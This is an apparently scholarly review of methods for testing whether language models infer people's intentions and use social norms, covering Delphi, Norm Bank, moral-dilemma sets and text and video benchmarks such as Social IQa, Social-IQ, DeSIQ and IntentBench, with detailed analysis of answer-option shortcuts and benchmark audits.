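Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral and conventional rules, citing psychologists who doubt that there is a coherent line between them. This is a defensible way to collect norms, but it loses information about motives, because people usually need a stronger reason to hurt someone than to dress strangely. A tester can check whether a model also mixes the two kinds of rules internally. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 open-weight models, using some prompts about morality and others about etiquette or prudence. Annotators rated the moral prompts 2.8 out of 3 for moral content and the others 0.2. Such controls help show whether a part of the model responds to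 moral content, to rules of any kind or to a single cue word.

Fraser and colleagues also adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral principles. Delphi's answers put personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. These answers resemble the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who supplied most of the training judgements.

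These results are less reliable than the ones from stories. Delphi learned from everyday acts, and abstract statements about morality seem to confuse it. Its support for the claim that following scripture can never be wrong was 10 out of 10 across ten wordings, but its support for the same claim about religious tradition was only 3.5 out of 10. It also rejected both the claim that following society's traditions can never be wrong and the claim that following them may be wrong.

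In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that the whole project rests on a mistake. They accept that a collection of judgements can describe what people think. But they argue that a model which labels a new act wrong is normative, whatever its builders intended, because the label implies how people ought to behave. Conflicting judgements are then a problem, because a description of society should include them but a guide to conduct cannot sensibly recommend both sides.

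Averaging the judgements doesn't solve this. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Anyone could check that average by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgement. The majority can also be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in parts of Europe. They add that nobody is accountable for a judgement that a model derives from the views of many crowd workers.

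In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has recorded moral views in many countries since 1981. The survey describes what most people think without prescribing it. They say users should read Delphi's answers the same way, and they reject any use of Delphi as a moral authority. They also point out that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, but concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts the way philosophers do. They admit that they impose some standards of their own, for instance when they treat the majority's answer as correct in testing the model.

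The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey shows how many people hold a view and where they live, while Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without indicating whose view this is or how many people share it. Its training data left out the annotators' estimates of agreement, so its answers could hardly include this information.

To understand someone's intentions, though, an observer needs a description of what that person's community expects, whether or not the observer approves. If a model's output were "most American crowd workers would call this rude", it would meet much of the objection and be more useful for understanding intentions.

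### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

People often judge harm more severely when someone uses it as a means to an end than when it is a side effect. The distinction concerns intention, because someone whose plan requires the harm must intend it, while someone who foresees it as a side effect may not want it at all. Knobe's chairman, who didn't care about the environment, foresaw harm to it as a side effect.

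In the classic examples, a runaway streetcar is heading for five workers. Fraser and colleagues asked Delphi about pulling a switch to send the streetcar towards one man instead, and Delphi replied "It's ok". It replied "It's not ok" when asked about pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. The man's death is a side effect in the first case and the means of saving the workers in the second, so Delphi seems to have drawn the right distinction.

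But the bridge story also involves physical force, and "push him" sounds much more violent than "pull the switch". Delphi condemned the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas, and on a questionnaire it rejected every statement that harm can be acceptable for a greater good. Its approval of pulling the switch is therefore the exception, and may come from the wording.

A larger set of stories can distinguish between these possibilities. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people whether each act was permissible. They counted a story as a yes if more than 60% said yes, as a no if fewer than 40% did, and as ambiguous otherwise. Delphi matched people on 22.6% of the stories, with a margin of error of 11.3 points, and GPT-4 matched them on 41.9%.

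The set contains 23 stories that count as yes, 10 as no and 29 as ambiguous, so answering "ambiguous" every time would score 46.8%, more than either model. The dilemmas are also mostly about life and death, very different from the rude remarks and broken promises in Norm Bank. Delphi's low score is good evidence that its training does not carry over to such dilemmas, but it doesn't show whether intentions were the difficulty.

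For that, Nie and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature of the stories separately. The effect of harm being a side effect, for example, is

average chance of "yes" when the harm is a side effect − average chance of "yes" when it is a means.

A positive number means that the model is more lenient towards side effects, as people are. None of the models showed a clear preference for side effects. Yet a GPT-3.5 model, given a few solved examples, correctly identified which features a moral story contained 70.9% of the time. A model may thus identify a feature that matters to people and still give it little weight in its verdict, much as GPT-5 correctly identified what Mary believed about the mouldy crisps but still judged her unreasonable.

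These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the stories differ in many ways besides the feature of interest. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a more controlled test. The scenarios follow a fixed plan that varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect and whether it would have happened anyway. In one experiment, 100 people rated scenarios with mild harms and benefits on whether the act was permissible and whether the person intended the bad outcome. When the harm was an avoidable means, people judged the act less permissible and the outcome more intentional. Claude 2, a general model from 2023, showed a similar pattern.

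The second question is the main improvement, because Delphi's critics and builders mostly asked the model only for a moral judgment. But a general impression that an act is bad could still shift both ratings together, as people's answers about the chairman suggest.

Small changes of wording can also show whether a model takes an act's purpose into account. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models' ratings matched people's well on 30 existing moral scenarios but often diverged from them when a few words changed. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. The models also gave low moral ratings to setting traps for rats as well as for cats. All four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are now old, but the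 result is still a good reason to test any model on new pairs of similarly worded scenarios as well as on familiar ones.

### Why accidents and attempts make a sharper test

In most of the examples so far, good intentions come with good results and bad intentions with bad ones, so a model could be right by judging the result alone. In accidents and failed attempts, the intention and the result don't match, so a model that ignores the intention can get the answer wrong.

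Suppose a man gives his neighbour some wild mushrooms. He either believes that they are safe or believes that they are poisonous and wants to make the neighbour ill. Independently of this, the mushrooms either make the neighbour ill or do him no harm. The table gives invented ratings of how badly the man behaved, from 0 to 10, by two imaginary models:

| Case | What the man believes | Result | Model that judges only results | Model that gives intentions more weight |
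|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | safe | no harm | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | safe | illness | 10 | 3 |
| Attempt | poisonous | no harm | 0 | 8 |
| Poisoning | poisonous | illness | 10 | 10 |

The models agree completely about the gift and the poisoning, so a test made only of such cases could not tell them apart. The accident and the attempt reveal the difference at once. To measure it, a tester can compare cases with the same result and different intentions:

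effect of intention = ½ × [(poisoning − accident) + (attempt − gift)].

The effect of the intention is 0 for the first model and ½ × (7 + 8) = 7.5 for the second. Comparing cases with the same intention and different results gives the effect of the result, which is 10 for the first model and 2.5 for the second. Delphi's three classes are rather coarse for this calculation, so the probability it assigns to a negative verdict would be a better measure.

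Delphi's training gives little reason to expect a good score, since Norm Bank does little to teach a model to use intentions. Neither Fraser and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues tested Delphi with this design. Some stories in *MoCa* vary whether a person knew what would happen, but the questions about them concern who caused the outcome, and *MoCa* reports no result for Delphi on these stories.

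A tester must also decide what counts as a correct answer, since a model scored against people's answers would get credit for copying the Knobe effect. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests holding models to a more objective standard, because most legal systems tie guilt closely to intention. The mushroom story has an objective answer, since the tester who wrote it decided what the man believed and wanted.

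The same story can also test inference, which Delphi's minimal pairs leave out. The tester replaces the sentence about the man's belief with evidence of it. In one version he cooks half the mushrooms for his own children, and in the other he throws away his own share and washes his hands. The model then has to use his actions to infer what he wanted.

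## Choosing a test of reasoning about intentions

Comparing two models takes hundreds of questions with answers that other people have checked, so most researchers use an existing test instead of writing their own. These tests differ in whether they use text or video, whether the model picks an answer or writes one, and who decided which answers are right. Many also do little to test whether a model understands motives.

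### Social IQa

*Social IQa* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) is the obvious first choice for testing a text model such as Delphi. It contains 37,588 questions about everyday situations, each with three options. In one situation, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small lift, and it is awkward. The model has to choose whether Tracy did this to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the lift, or to get flirty with him. The story doesn't include the fact that Tracy was squeezing in, so the model has to infer it. Knowing that people normally avoid such contact helps to explain the awkwardness, but the word "accidentally" already rules out flirting.

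Crowd workers wrote the questions in stages. One worker turned a short event, such as someone spilling something all over the floor, into a full sentence. Another added detail, adapted a ready-made question and wrote two right answers. Workers wrote some of the wrong options to resemble the right answers in topic, length and style. The other wrong options are right answers to a different question about the same situation. For example, "have slippery hands" is a good answer to what came before Alex spilled food, so it can serve as a wrong option for what Alex will want to do next.

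Sap and colleagues used these switched answers because people tend to write deliberately wrong answers in a recognisable tone. The switched answers also suit a test of intentions, because the motive, causes and consequences of a person's act all fit the story, and the model has to pick out the motive.

The right answer to each question is the one that most of the workers checking it chose. When new workers answered samples of 900 questions, they chose that answer 87% of the time on the development set, which researchers use while building a model, and 84% on the final test set. A model that scores well above this has probably learned the habits of these particular workers.

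Only 12% of the questions are about motives. The largest groups are about what someone will want to do next (29%) and how someone will feel (21%), so an overall score mostly measures other things. Researchers often use only the development set, as *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) did to test general models. That set has 1,954 questions, of which roughly 230 would be about motives if the proportions are the same. On 230 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a small gain from norm training would be hard to detect.

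### When training data and test share a source

The events in Social IQa come from ATOMIC, the collection of everyday inferences behind COMET. For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) had workers write 877,000 inferences of nine kinds about roughly 24,000 short events. One kind is the person's intention, such as to report a crime when the event is calling the police. Other workers checked a sample and accepted 91% of the intentions. Social IQa turns the same nine kinds of inference into questions.

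Training a model on ATOMIC therefore also prepares it for Social IQa. Sap and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting the questions in the same way as the ATOMIC events, so a model trained only on ATOMIC's training portion has not seen the events in the test. But it has still learned the same kinds of inference, in a similar style, from workers on the same crowdsourcing site, so a gain on Social IQa would be weak evidence that it understands intentions better in general. A gain would be even weaker evidence for a model trained on all of ATOMIC, which has also seen recorded motives for the events in the test.

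Delphi has a more direct advantage, because its builders started from UNICORN, which had already been trained on Social IQa. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports a score of 83.2% before any norm training, so close to the human score that training on norms could add little. Even with plain T5 as the starting point, Norm Bank may overlap with Social IQa, since ATOMIC and *Social Chemistry 101* both took material from the same collection of five-sentence stories. A tester can search for shared sentences and remove them.

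### False-belief tests, and what they should measure

In the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The model must say where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "on the table", it has to distinguish where the sandwich is from where Sally thinks it is. In another version, Sam finds a closed bag that contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and the model must say what Sam believes is inside. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

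As with the mushrooms, the story's writer decides the right answer. But nobody has to work out why Sally wants the sandwich, so these stories cannot show whether a model infers motives. They are more useful as a control, because knowing social norms doesn't help a model work out where a sandwich is. If norm training raises scores on false beliefs as much as scores on motives, the model has probably just become better at answering questions.

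Hu and colleagues argue that most tests of reasoning about intentions measure the wrong thing, because they check whether a model's answers match people's and not how it reaches them. They compare this to a program that gets multiplication problems right by looking up the answers in a table instead of multiplying. Adding entries to the table raises the program's score without changing how it works. They think something similar happens when a company trains a model on published examples of its failures, so they recommend testing models that nobody is still updating, preferably open ones.

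A model can also get a question right for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

A model can also fail a test even if it understands beliefs. When researchers made the popcorn bag transparent, models that had solved the original story still answered that Sam would expect chocolate. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked theory of mind, but people also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A model might understand beliefs but fail to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control questions for such extra demands, and measuring how people do instead of assuming they would get everything right.

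Some researchers prefer tests such as AGENT, which covers basic principles of how people pursue goals, including how they weigh effort against reward. They can train a model on scenes in which someone crosses a bridge to avoid walking round a pit, then test it on scenes in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier, where the same principle applies in a new situation. A similar test for norms could train a model on people who make noise at night and test it on people who jump queues. In both cases, someone who breaks the norm probably has a stronger reason than usual.

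Psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. People may use something like a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a conclusion. A test designed around one of these methods could penalise a model that reliably gets the right answers by another. Testing a model on new situations is useful whichever account is correct, because it shows whether the model has learned more than its training examples.

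### Sarcasm and other unstated intentions

In conversation, people often mean something other than what they say. *SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) uses 243 dialogues with sarcasm or irony from the television comedy Friends. Language models wrote 5,320 possible inferences about the dialogues, and crowd workers rated 1,400 of these on a scale from 0% to 100% true. In an invented example, a man whose date has not turned up says "what a perfect evening", and the model has to rate the inference that he wants sympathy. To rate it well, the model must recognize that he doesn't mean what he says and work out why he says it.

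None of the six models tested came close to matching people's ratings. The best, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.15 with them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. However, the models did not simply give a rating. Each wrote one argument for the inference and one against it, and then scored both. With s₊ as the score of the argument for and s₋ as the score of the argument against, the final rating was

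s₊(1 − s₋) / [s₊(1 − s₋) + (1 − s₊)s₋].

If a model scores the two arguments equally, the result is 0.5, however obvious the inference is. A model that can argue well for any conclusion may therefore appear to understand nothing, so the low correlations are weak evidence about understanding.

Another weakness of the ratings is that a model could get a small average error by staying near people's average, which was 0.86. Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest average error of the six models, although its ratings had almost no relation to people's. Friends is also so famous that models have probably read scripts and discussions of it.

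### What video adds

In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that text-only tests of emotional intelligence measure a different ability, because people also show emotion through their faces, voices and timing. Inflection AI funded their work. The argument is weaker for intentions, since a sentence or two can often give all the relevant information, as with Mary and the mouldy crisps. But Hu and colleagues point out that a written story makes every detail it mentions seem relevant, while someone watching a video has to notice which details matter.

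Social-IQ was an early video test of reasoning about intentions. The version audited in *DeSIQ* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2023) has 1,015 videos and 6,090 questions. Each question has four right and three wrong answers, which testers use to make sets of two or four options. According to *Towards Social AI* (2024), the questions cover the causes and intentions behind a situation, how and why people act, and their mental states and attitudes. Social-IQ 2.0 has 1,132 videos and 7,102 questions, each with one right and three wrong answers. Nearly half its videos also appear in the first version, so training on one version and testing on the other does not cleanly separate the training and test data. Guo and colleagues found that models could often pick the right option in either version without the video or even the question.

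A typical question is "Why is the audience laughing?" The answer may depend on a joke, a facial expression or someone's embarrassment. *Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people answer about 85% of the Social-IQ 2.0 questions correctly, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1% with the video and a transcript. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller text-only model, scored 64.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. A text model like Delphi can therefore take this test from transcripts, but some of its score may come from the faulty answer options.

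Kong, Zu and colleagues (2025) tried to make such guessing harder in *SIV-Bench*. They collected 2,792 short clips from TikTok and YouTube and had a language model write questions about them. They discarded every question that three models all answered correctly, and kept the rest only if human annotators agreed on an answer. The annotators also wrote harder questions, bringing the total to 5,455. Some questions ask what a person intends, and others ask, for example, whether two people are a boss and an employee or just colleagues.

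Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 62.4%. It was right about visible details 85% of the time but about emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships only 55% of the time. Models did moderately well on intentions and worst on relationships. In one error, models took two friends in different teams' uniforms for teammates, although different uniforms usually mean that people are opponents. Knowledge of conventions might prevent this kind of mistake. Such mistakes also affect judgments of intentions, because a coach and a teammate may criticize a player for different reasons.

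On 200 especially hard questions, people scored 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0%. Kong and colleagues chose these questions because models had done worst on them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary ones.

All these tests rely on people to judge what someone in a story or video was thinking. In *SocialReasonBench*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead used *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches according to the player's choices. They could check the answers to 532 questions, each with six options, against the game's script and its chart of possible outcomes. In one scene, Agent Alpha must decide whether to withdraw a police helicopter at Agent Beta's request. The question is what would happen if Alpha refused. In the game, Beta becomes more agitated, but GPT-4o chose an answer based on the wind from the helicopter's rotor.

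The wrong options are designed to show why a model fails. For example, when asked what caused Beta's breakdown, models often attributed it to Beta's personality and overlooked the helicopter. The neighbour who hears a blender at five in the morning and concludes that its owner is rude may be making the same mistake.

Seventy-four of the questions are about intentions. People got 93% of these right and GPT-4o 85%, a difference of only six questions. The gap was much larger on questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, where people scored 88%, Gemini 3 Pro 62% and GPT-4o 50%. GPT-4o was given 32 still frames without sound and Gemini the full video, so their scores are not a fair comparison of the two models. GPT-4o's scores still suggest that recognising an intention is easier than predicting what would follow from a different choice.

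The game also has drawbacks. Many of its characters are androids, and the writers may have made the characters' motives clearer than real people's. Huang, Shi and colleagues changed the characters' names so that models could not rely on training text about the game, but a model might still recognise the pictures. The 21 questions about moral dilemmas seem closest to norm training, but the answer scored as correct is the one most players chose, and players may choose differently in a game than they would in life.

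### Asking for a description

A model that picks the right option may be unable to describe what the video shows. In *Social Caption*, Mathur and colleagues had ten models describe 50 of the Social-IQ 2.0 videos, once in general and once with a focus on a particular question. Two people rated each description on six five-point scales, for a total between 6 and 30.

Models with similar multiple-choice scores can differ in how well they describe what matters for a particular question. Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2.5-VL, which are similar in size, scored 68.4% and 70.0% on multiple choice. On these descriptions, however, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 8.9, close to the minimum, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 23.5. By contrast, GPT-4o beat the much smaller MiniCPM-V 2.6 by almost nine percentage points on multiple choice, but people rated their descriptions for particular questions about equally.

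Qwen2.5-Omni may have scored low for reasons other than misunderstanding the people in the videos. Two of the six scales measure detail and how well the model followed its instructions, and Mathur and colleagues suggest that its design for fast, continuous responses may have made its descriptions less coherent. None of the scales measures only whether the model got the motive right, so a tester interested in intentions would have to add one that does.

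Free-form answers also take a lot of work to score. Mathur and colleagues found that models used as judges agreed fairly well with people on which descriptions were good, but were usually more generous. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own general descriptions an average of 29.96 out of 30, while people gave them 26.14. Such scores are better for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough, and a model should not judge its own answers.

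### Matching the test to the claim

The table compares the tests on three points that affect the choice. Social-IQ 2.0 and SocialNLI mix questions about motives with other questions.

| Test | Questions about motives | Score from guessing | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 12% | 33% | 84–87% |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | mixed with others | 25% | about 85% |
| SocialNLI | mixed with others | does not apply | none for the ratings |
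| SIV-Bench | one of ten question types | 20% | 74% on the hardest 200 |
| SocialReasonBench | 14% | 17% | 93% on intentions |

Text is a better choice than video for a first test of norm training. Norm Bank consists of text, and a model that fails on a video may have missed a gesture rather than misjudged a motive. The motive questions in Social IQa are a reasonable start if the model hasn't been trained on Social IQa or ATOMIC. A tester could also ask some of these questions without the answer options and have people rate the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Video matters more for testing whether a model understands people in ordinary life.

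However, none of these tests keeps the act the same and changes only the norm, as Uttich and Lombrozo did with industry standards. A tester would have to write that comparison, which would show most directly whether a model uses norms to infer motives. The tester could set the blender story in the afternoon in one version and at five in the morning in the other, then ask the model how likely the woman is to have a pressing reason in each. If norm training helps in the way its supporters hope, the two estimates should differ more clearly in the norm-trained copy.

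## Checking the test for shortcuts

Social IQa switches answers between questions because answers written to be wrong tend to have a recognisable tone. A model trained on enough of them can learn to pick out the right answers without understanding anyone in the story. Tests of norm training are especially vulnerable to this because the usual experiment further trains both copies of a model on the test's own examples before comparing them.

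*Social-IQ*, by Zadeh, Chan and colleagues, describes a video test built with this risk in mind. Fifty trained students worked on it for 14 months. The students who wrote the right answers also wrote the wrong ones, other students checked both, and the two kinds had similar lengths. The team then trained a simple model on the questions and options without the videos. It scored 57.02% with two options and 28.61% with four, where guessing would give 50% and 25%, and the team concluded that the test had minimal bias. Four years later, Guo and colleagues gave T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, only the answer options, and it got every question right.

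### Six checks on a multiple-choice test

Guo and colleagues define six checks. Two of them change what the model sees or how capable it is:

1. Hide the question and the video, and train the model on the options alone. Its score should stay at chance.
2. Use a stronger model. It may do better, but a near-perfect score suggests that the test is too easy.

The other four checks swap answer options after the model has trained on the original ones. In an invented example, one question is why Ana left the party. The right option is "Tom's joke hurt her" and the wrong one is "She wanted to count the clouds". Another question is how a waiter treats a couple. The right option is "He is polite but in a hurry" and the wrong one is "He is training for the Olympics".

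3. Replace Ana's wrong option with the waiter's wrong option. The joke is still there, so the score should hardly change.
4. Replace Ana's wrong option with the waiter's right one. Anyone who understands the question should still choose the joke.
5. Replace Ana's right option with the waiter's wrong one. Neither option now answers the question, so the model should have to guess.
6. Replace Ana's right option with the waiter's right one. The waiter's manners don't explain why Ana left, so again the model should have to guess.

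The table shows how often T5-small picked the option in the right answer's place, as a percentage. The question and video were hidden throughout.

| Options that T5-small saw | Social-IQ, two options | Social-IQ, four options | Social-IQ 2.0, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 100 | 100 | 63.35 |
| Wrong ones replaced by wrong ones from elsewhere | 97.37 | 99.97 | 59.66 |
| Wrong ones replaced by right ones from elsewhere | 50.21 | 25.03 | 24.72 |
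| Right one replaced by a wrong one from elsewhere | 49.93 | 23.76 | 23.72 |
| Right one replaced by a right one from elsewhere | 97.25 | 100 | 62.36 |

T5-small scored 100% on Social-IQ without the video or the question, so a high score requires neither. That result doesn't show where the cue is. Contradictions between each wrong option and the right option next to it can't be the main explanation, because T5-small still scored 97.37% when the wrong options came from other questions.

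The 97.25% is the most damaging result. T5-small chose a right answer taken from another question almost as reliably as it chose the real one, so it had learned what right answers look like in general. It would have picked the answer about the waiter's good manners over the one about the clouds regardless of the question.

The 50.21% shows that T5-small could not choose between two right answers without seeing the question, but a person would have to guess too. The figure does rule out a fault in the set-up, such as always listing the right option first, which would have kept the score at 100%. The 49.93% shows that T5-small could not tell wrong options apart either, so the cue must lie in some general difference between right and wrong options. Guo and colleagues plotted numerical representations of all the options and found two clearly separate groups, but did not identify the words or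 tone that separate them.

A model has to learn this cue from examples. GPT-3, which was not trained on Social-IQ, scored only 58.26% with two options, even when it was given the question. The simple model that Zadeh and colleagues used was trained on Social-IQ but was apparently too weak to find the cue. A control model should therefore be at least as capable as the models being tested and get the same training.

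### What the video adds to a biased test

Social-IQ 2.0 has mostly new questions and answers, and the shortcut in it is weaker. If T5-small recognised the right option on some questions and guessed on the rest, it recognised about half of them:

(63.35 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 0.51.

Giving T5-small more information made almost no difference. It scored 64.63% with the question added, 64.06% with the question and transcript, and 62.28% with the question and video. A researcher who ran only the test with the question and video could report a score 37 points above chance and attribute it to social understanding, although the model did slightly better without either one.

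Larger models have the same problem. In *VEGAS*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained Video-LLaVA, which takes both text and video, on Social-IQ 2.0. It scored 69.57% when given only the answer options, 77.77% with the question added, and 77.34% with the video added as well. So adding the video did not improve the score, most of which the model could get from the options alone.

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question makes it easier to see what a model has understood. In one video, a woman goes on ironing while a man talks to her, and the question is why she doesn't turn round. The correct option is that she doesn't want to face him. When Li and colleagues had their model, VEGAS, answer from the video in its own words, it wrote that she was focused on the ironing, which describes the scene reasonably well but misses her motive. A multiple-choice score could have hidden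 this mistake, because the model could have reached the correct option by ruling out wrong ones, such as that the woman is deaf.

### DeSIQ: right answers as distractors

Because T5-small could not tell one right answer from another, Guo and colleagues built DeSIQ by replacing every wrong option in Social-IQ with a right answer to a different question. In one version the replacements come from other videos. In a harder version they come from the same video, so they are more likely to mention the same people. Guo and colleagues changed both the training and test questions so that a model could not learn the old cue. They also built DeSIQ-2.0 from Social-IQ 2.0, using replacements from other videos.

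The repair worked well for two options. T5-small scored between 48.7% and 50.2% from the options alone, depending on the version of DeSIQ and how the model combined its inputs. With four options, it still scored between 29% and 36%, and the norm-trained T5-small-Delphi scored between 28% and 38%. The test set has 762 questions, so guessing would usually give between about 22% and 28%. Some cue probably remains in the four-option version, though Guo and colleagues don't explain it. They also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

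A larger problem appears when the model can see the question. The next table gives T5-small's scores, as percentages, when it read all its inputs together:

| Test | Options only | With question | With question and transcript | With question and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSIQ, other videos, two options | 49.5 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| DeSIQ, other videos, four options | 36.3 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
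| DeSIQ, same video, two options | 48.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| DeSIQ, same video, four options | 29.2 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| DeSIQ-2.0, four options | 28.1 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 68.9 |

With two options, the question accounts for nearly all of the improvement over guessing, and the transcript or video adds at most about three points. A model may therefore be matching answers to questions. If the question is why Ana left a party, for example, a model can reject "He is polite but in a hurry" without seeing the video, because the answer is about a man and doesn't give a reason. Taking distractors from the same video removes some of these clues, since the wrong option may also be about Ana. But a model can still reject an option like "She gets on well with the host" because it doesn't explain why she left.

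The results with four options are less consistent. The transcript and video add eight to ten points when distractors come from other videos, but the video lowers the score when the distractors come from the same video. On DeSIQ-2.0, sound raises the score to 74.13%, but giving the model the transcript, video and sound together lowers it to 37.72%. More information about a scene should not make it harder to understand, so these drops probably reflect the limits of a small text model with video and sound attached. For the same reason, a small gain from video is weak evidence about how much of the test depends on the video.

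### Why stronger models found the repaired test easier

Two of DeSIQ's three creators later tested stronger models on it, in effect applying their own second check. In *Mitigating Language Bias of LMMs in Social Intelligence Understanding with Virtual Counterfactual Calibration*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that Video-LLaVA, without training on either test, scored 61.06% on Social-IQ 2.0 and 85.69% on DeSIQ-2.0. Another video model, CREMA, reached 98.29% on DeSIQ-2.0 after training. The repaired test was much easier than the biased one, and too easy by the standard that Guo and colleagues had set.

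The likely reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the distractors no longer sound wrong but often have little to do with the question, which a capable model can detect. T5-small had trouble with DeSIQ partly because it was bad at matching questions and answers. A revised test that a weak model fails can therefore still contain shortcuts that a strong model can use.

This matters for Social IQa too, because many of its distractors are switched answers much like those in the same-video version of DeSIQ. A model that learned only which answers fit questions about motives and which fit questions about consequences could reject some distractors without using the story. Anyone who uses Social IQa should also run it with the story hidden before trusting a gain.

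A model that answers without the story isn't always taking a shortcut, however. People also have expectations about why others act, and these are often right. When Chen and colleagues used a method that subtracts what the model would have answered without the video, Video-LLaVA's score on Social-IQ 2.0 fell from 61.06% to 58.23%. Some of what the method subtracted was useful knowledge. But expectations mislead when someone behaves unusually. In one video, a woman laughs about not knowing the route, and Video-LLaVA answered that she was confused, as many people would be in her situation.

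Chen and colleagues then trained a small network to correct Video-LLaVA only where its expectations led to wrong answers, which raised the score to 78.32%. The network takes the question and options as input and is trained on the test's own training examples, so some of this gain may come from the same cue that T5-small used. Only a run with the options alone could rule that out.

Norm training is a way of giving a model more expectations about people. A norm-trained copy may therefore do better even with the story hidden, and a tester has to subtract that gain before concluding that the copy understands stories better. The part of the gain that depends on the story is

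(norm-trained copy with story − norm-trained copy without story) − (plain copy with story − plain copy without story).

Suppose the norm-trained copy scores 70% with the story and 62% without it, while the plain copy scores 66% and 58%. Norm training has added four points in both cases, but the formula gives zero because each copy gains eight points from seeing the story. The training may have taught the copy something true about people, or helped it recognise how workers write right answers. Either way, there is no sign that the copy uses the events of the story any better.

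### IntentBench and the 2026 audit

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attempted another repair in *HumanOmniV2*. Their test, IntentBench, has 2,689 questions about 633 videos. Social-IQ 2.0 supplied 2,356 of the questions, and the rest are about emotions and lying. They used GPT-4o with text only to find challenging questions, and replaced easy wrong options. They then checked by hand that each question required more than text. GPT-4o's score on the Social-IQ part fell from 75.71% to 60.02%, which suggested that the repair had worked.

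One example shows both how weak the original distractors could be and the risk in replacing them. A man who makes videos about model railways asks viewers for more comments, and the right answer is that he wants to see what his subscribers think. One original distractor was that he wanted to increase his electricity bill, which anyone could reject. The replacements are that he wants to share his passion, that he enjoys the support he gets, and that he wants to educate his viewers. These are far more plausible, but the second may also be correct. In the transcript he thanks his supporters and mentions how much he appreciates them, so enjoying their support could well be part of his motive.

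Another question is whether the people in a video are angry. The correct answer is yes, because they kept interrupting each other. One replacement distractor is yes, they are yelling at each other. It is hard to see why a model should lose a point for choosing it.

*Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2026) later reported a full audit. The replacements were right answers to other questions about the same video, as in the harder version of DeSIQ, and at least one option had been swapped in 54% of the Social-IQ questions. The team gave four small language models the questions and options without the videos, and counted how many questions all four answered correctly. With four options per question, four models guessing independently would all be right on about one question in 256.

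All four models were right on 26.1% of the IntentBench questions, compared with 24.4% of the same questions with their original options. If anything, the swaps made the questions slightly easier for text-only models. De Vries and colleagues think that a swapped-in option often fits the question badly, the same weakness Chen and colleagues found in DeSIQ-2.0.

Selecting the questions hadn't helped either. A random set of other Social-IQ 2.0 questions gave 24.2%, almost the same as the selected ones. Yang and colleagues had selected whole videos, so they kept easy questions along with hard ones. They had also used GPT-4o both to find the hard questions and to measure the test's difficulty. Questions that are hard for one model may not be hard for another, so the fall of nearly 16 points in GPT-4o's score probably exaggerated how much harder the test had become.

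The swaps did make the questions harder for models given the video. Yang and colleagues' own model, HumanOmniV2, scored 75.9% on the 1,264 questions with swapped options and 88.1% when the auditors restored the original options. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this is because a swapped-in option is usually true of the video, even though it answers a different question. A model given the video may therefore find evidence for the wrong option, while a model given only text has no such evidence to mislead it. The swaps made the test worse at measuring video understanding because they narrowed the gap between models with and without the video.

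### Broken questions

De Vries and colleagues removed 192 of the 2,356 Social-IQ questions, or about 8%, because they had no defensible answer. In 57 of these, an option had been swapped, sometimes for one identical to the right answer. The other 135 had problems that came from Social-IQ 2.0 itself. One answer marked as right was "this is a test", and another was "I do not speak Spanish". Some questions offered both "yes" and "yes" with a reason, but only one was marked as correct.

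The auditors ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked, using simple text searches, a language model and the errors of several trained models. They read down the list until they had found 300 sound questions in a row, by which point they had checked more than half of the questions. A tester with only a few hundred questions about motives could read them all.

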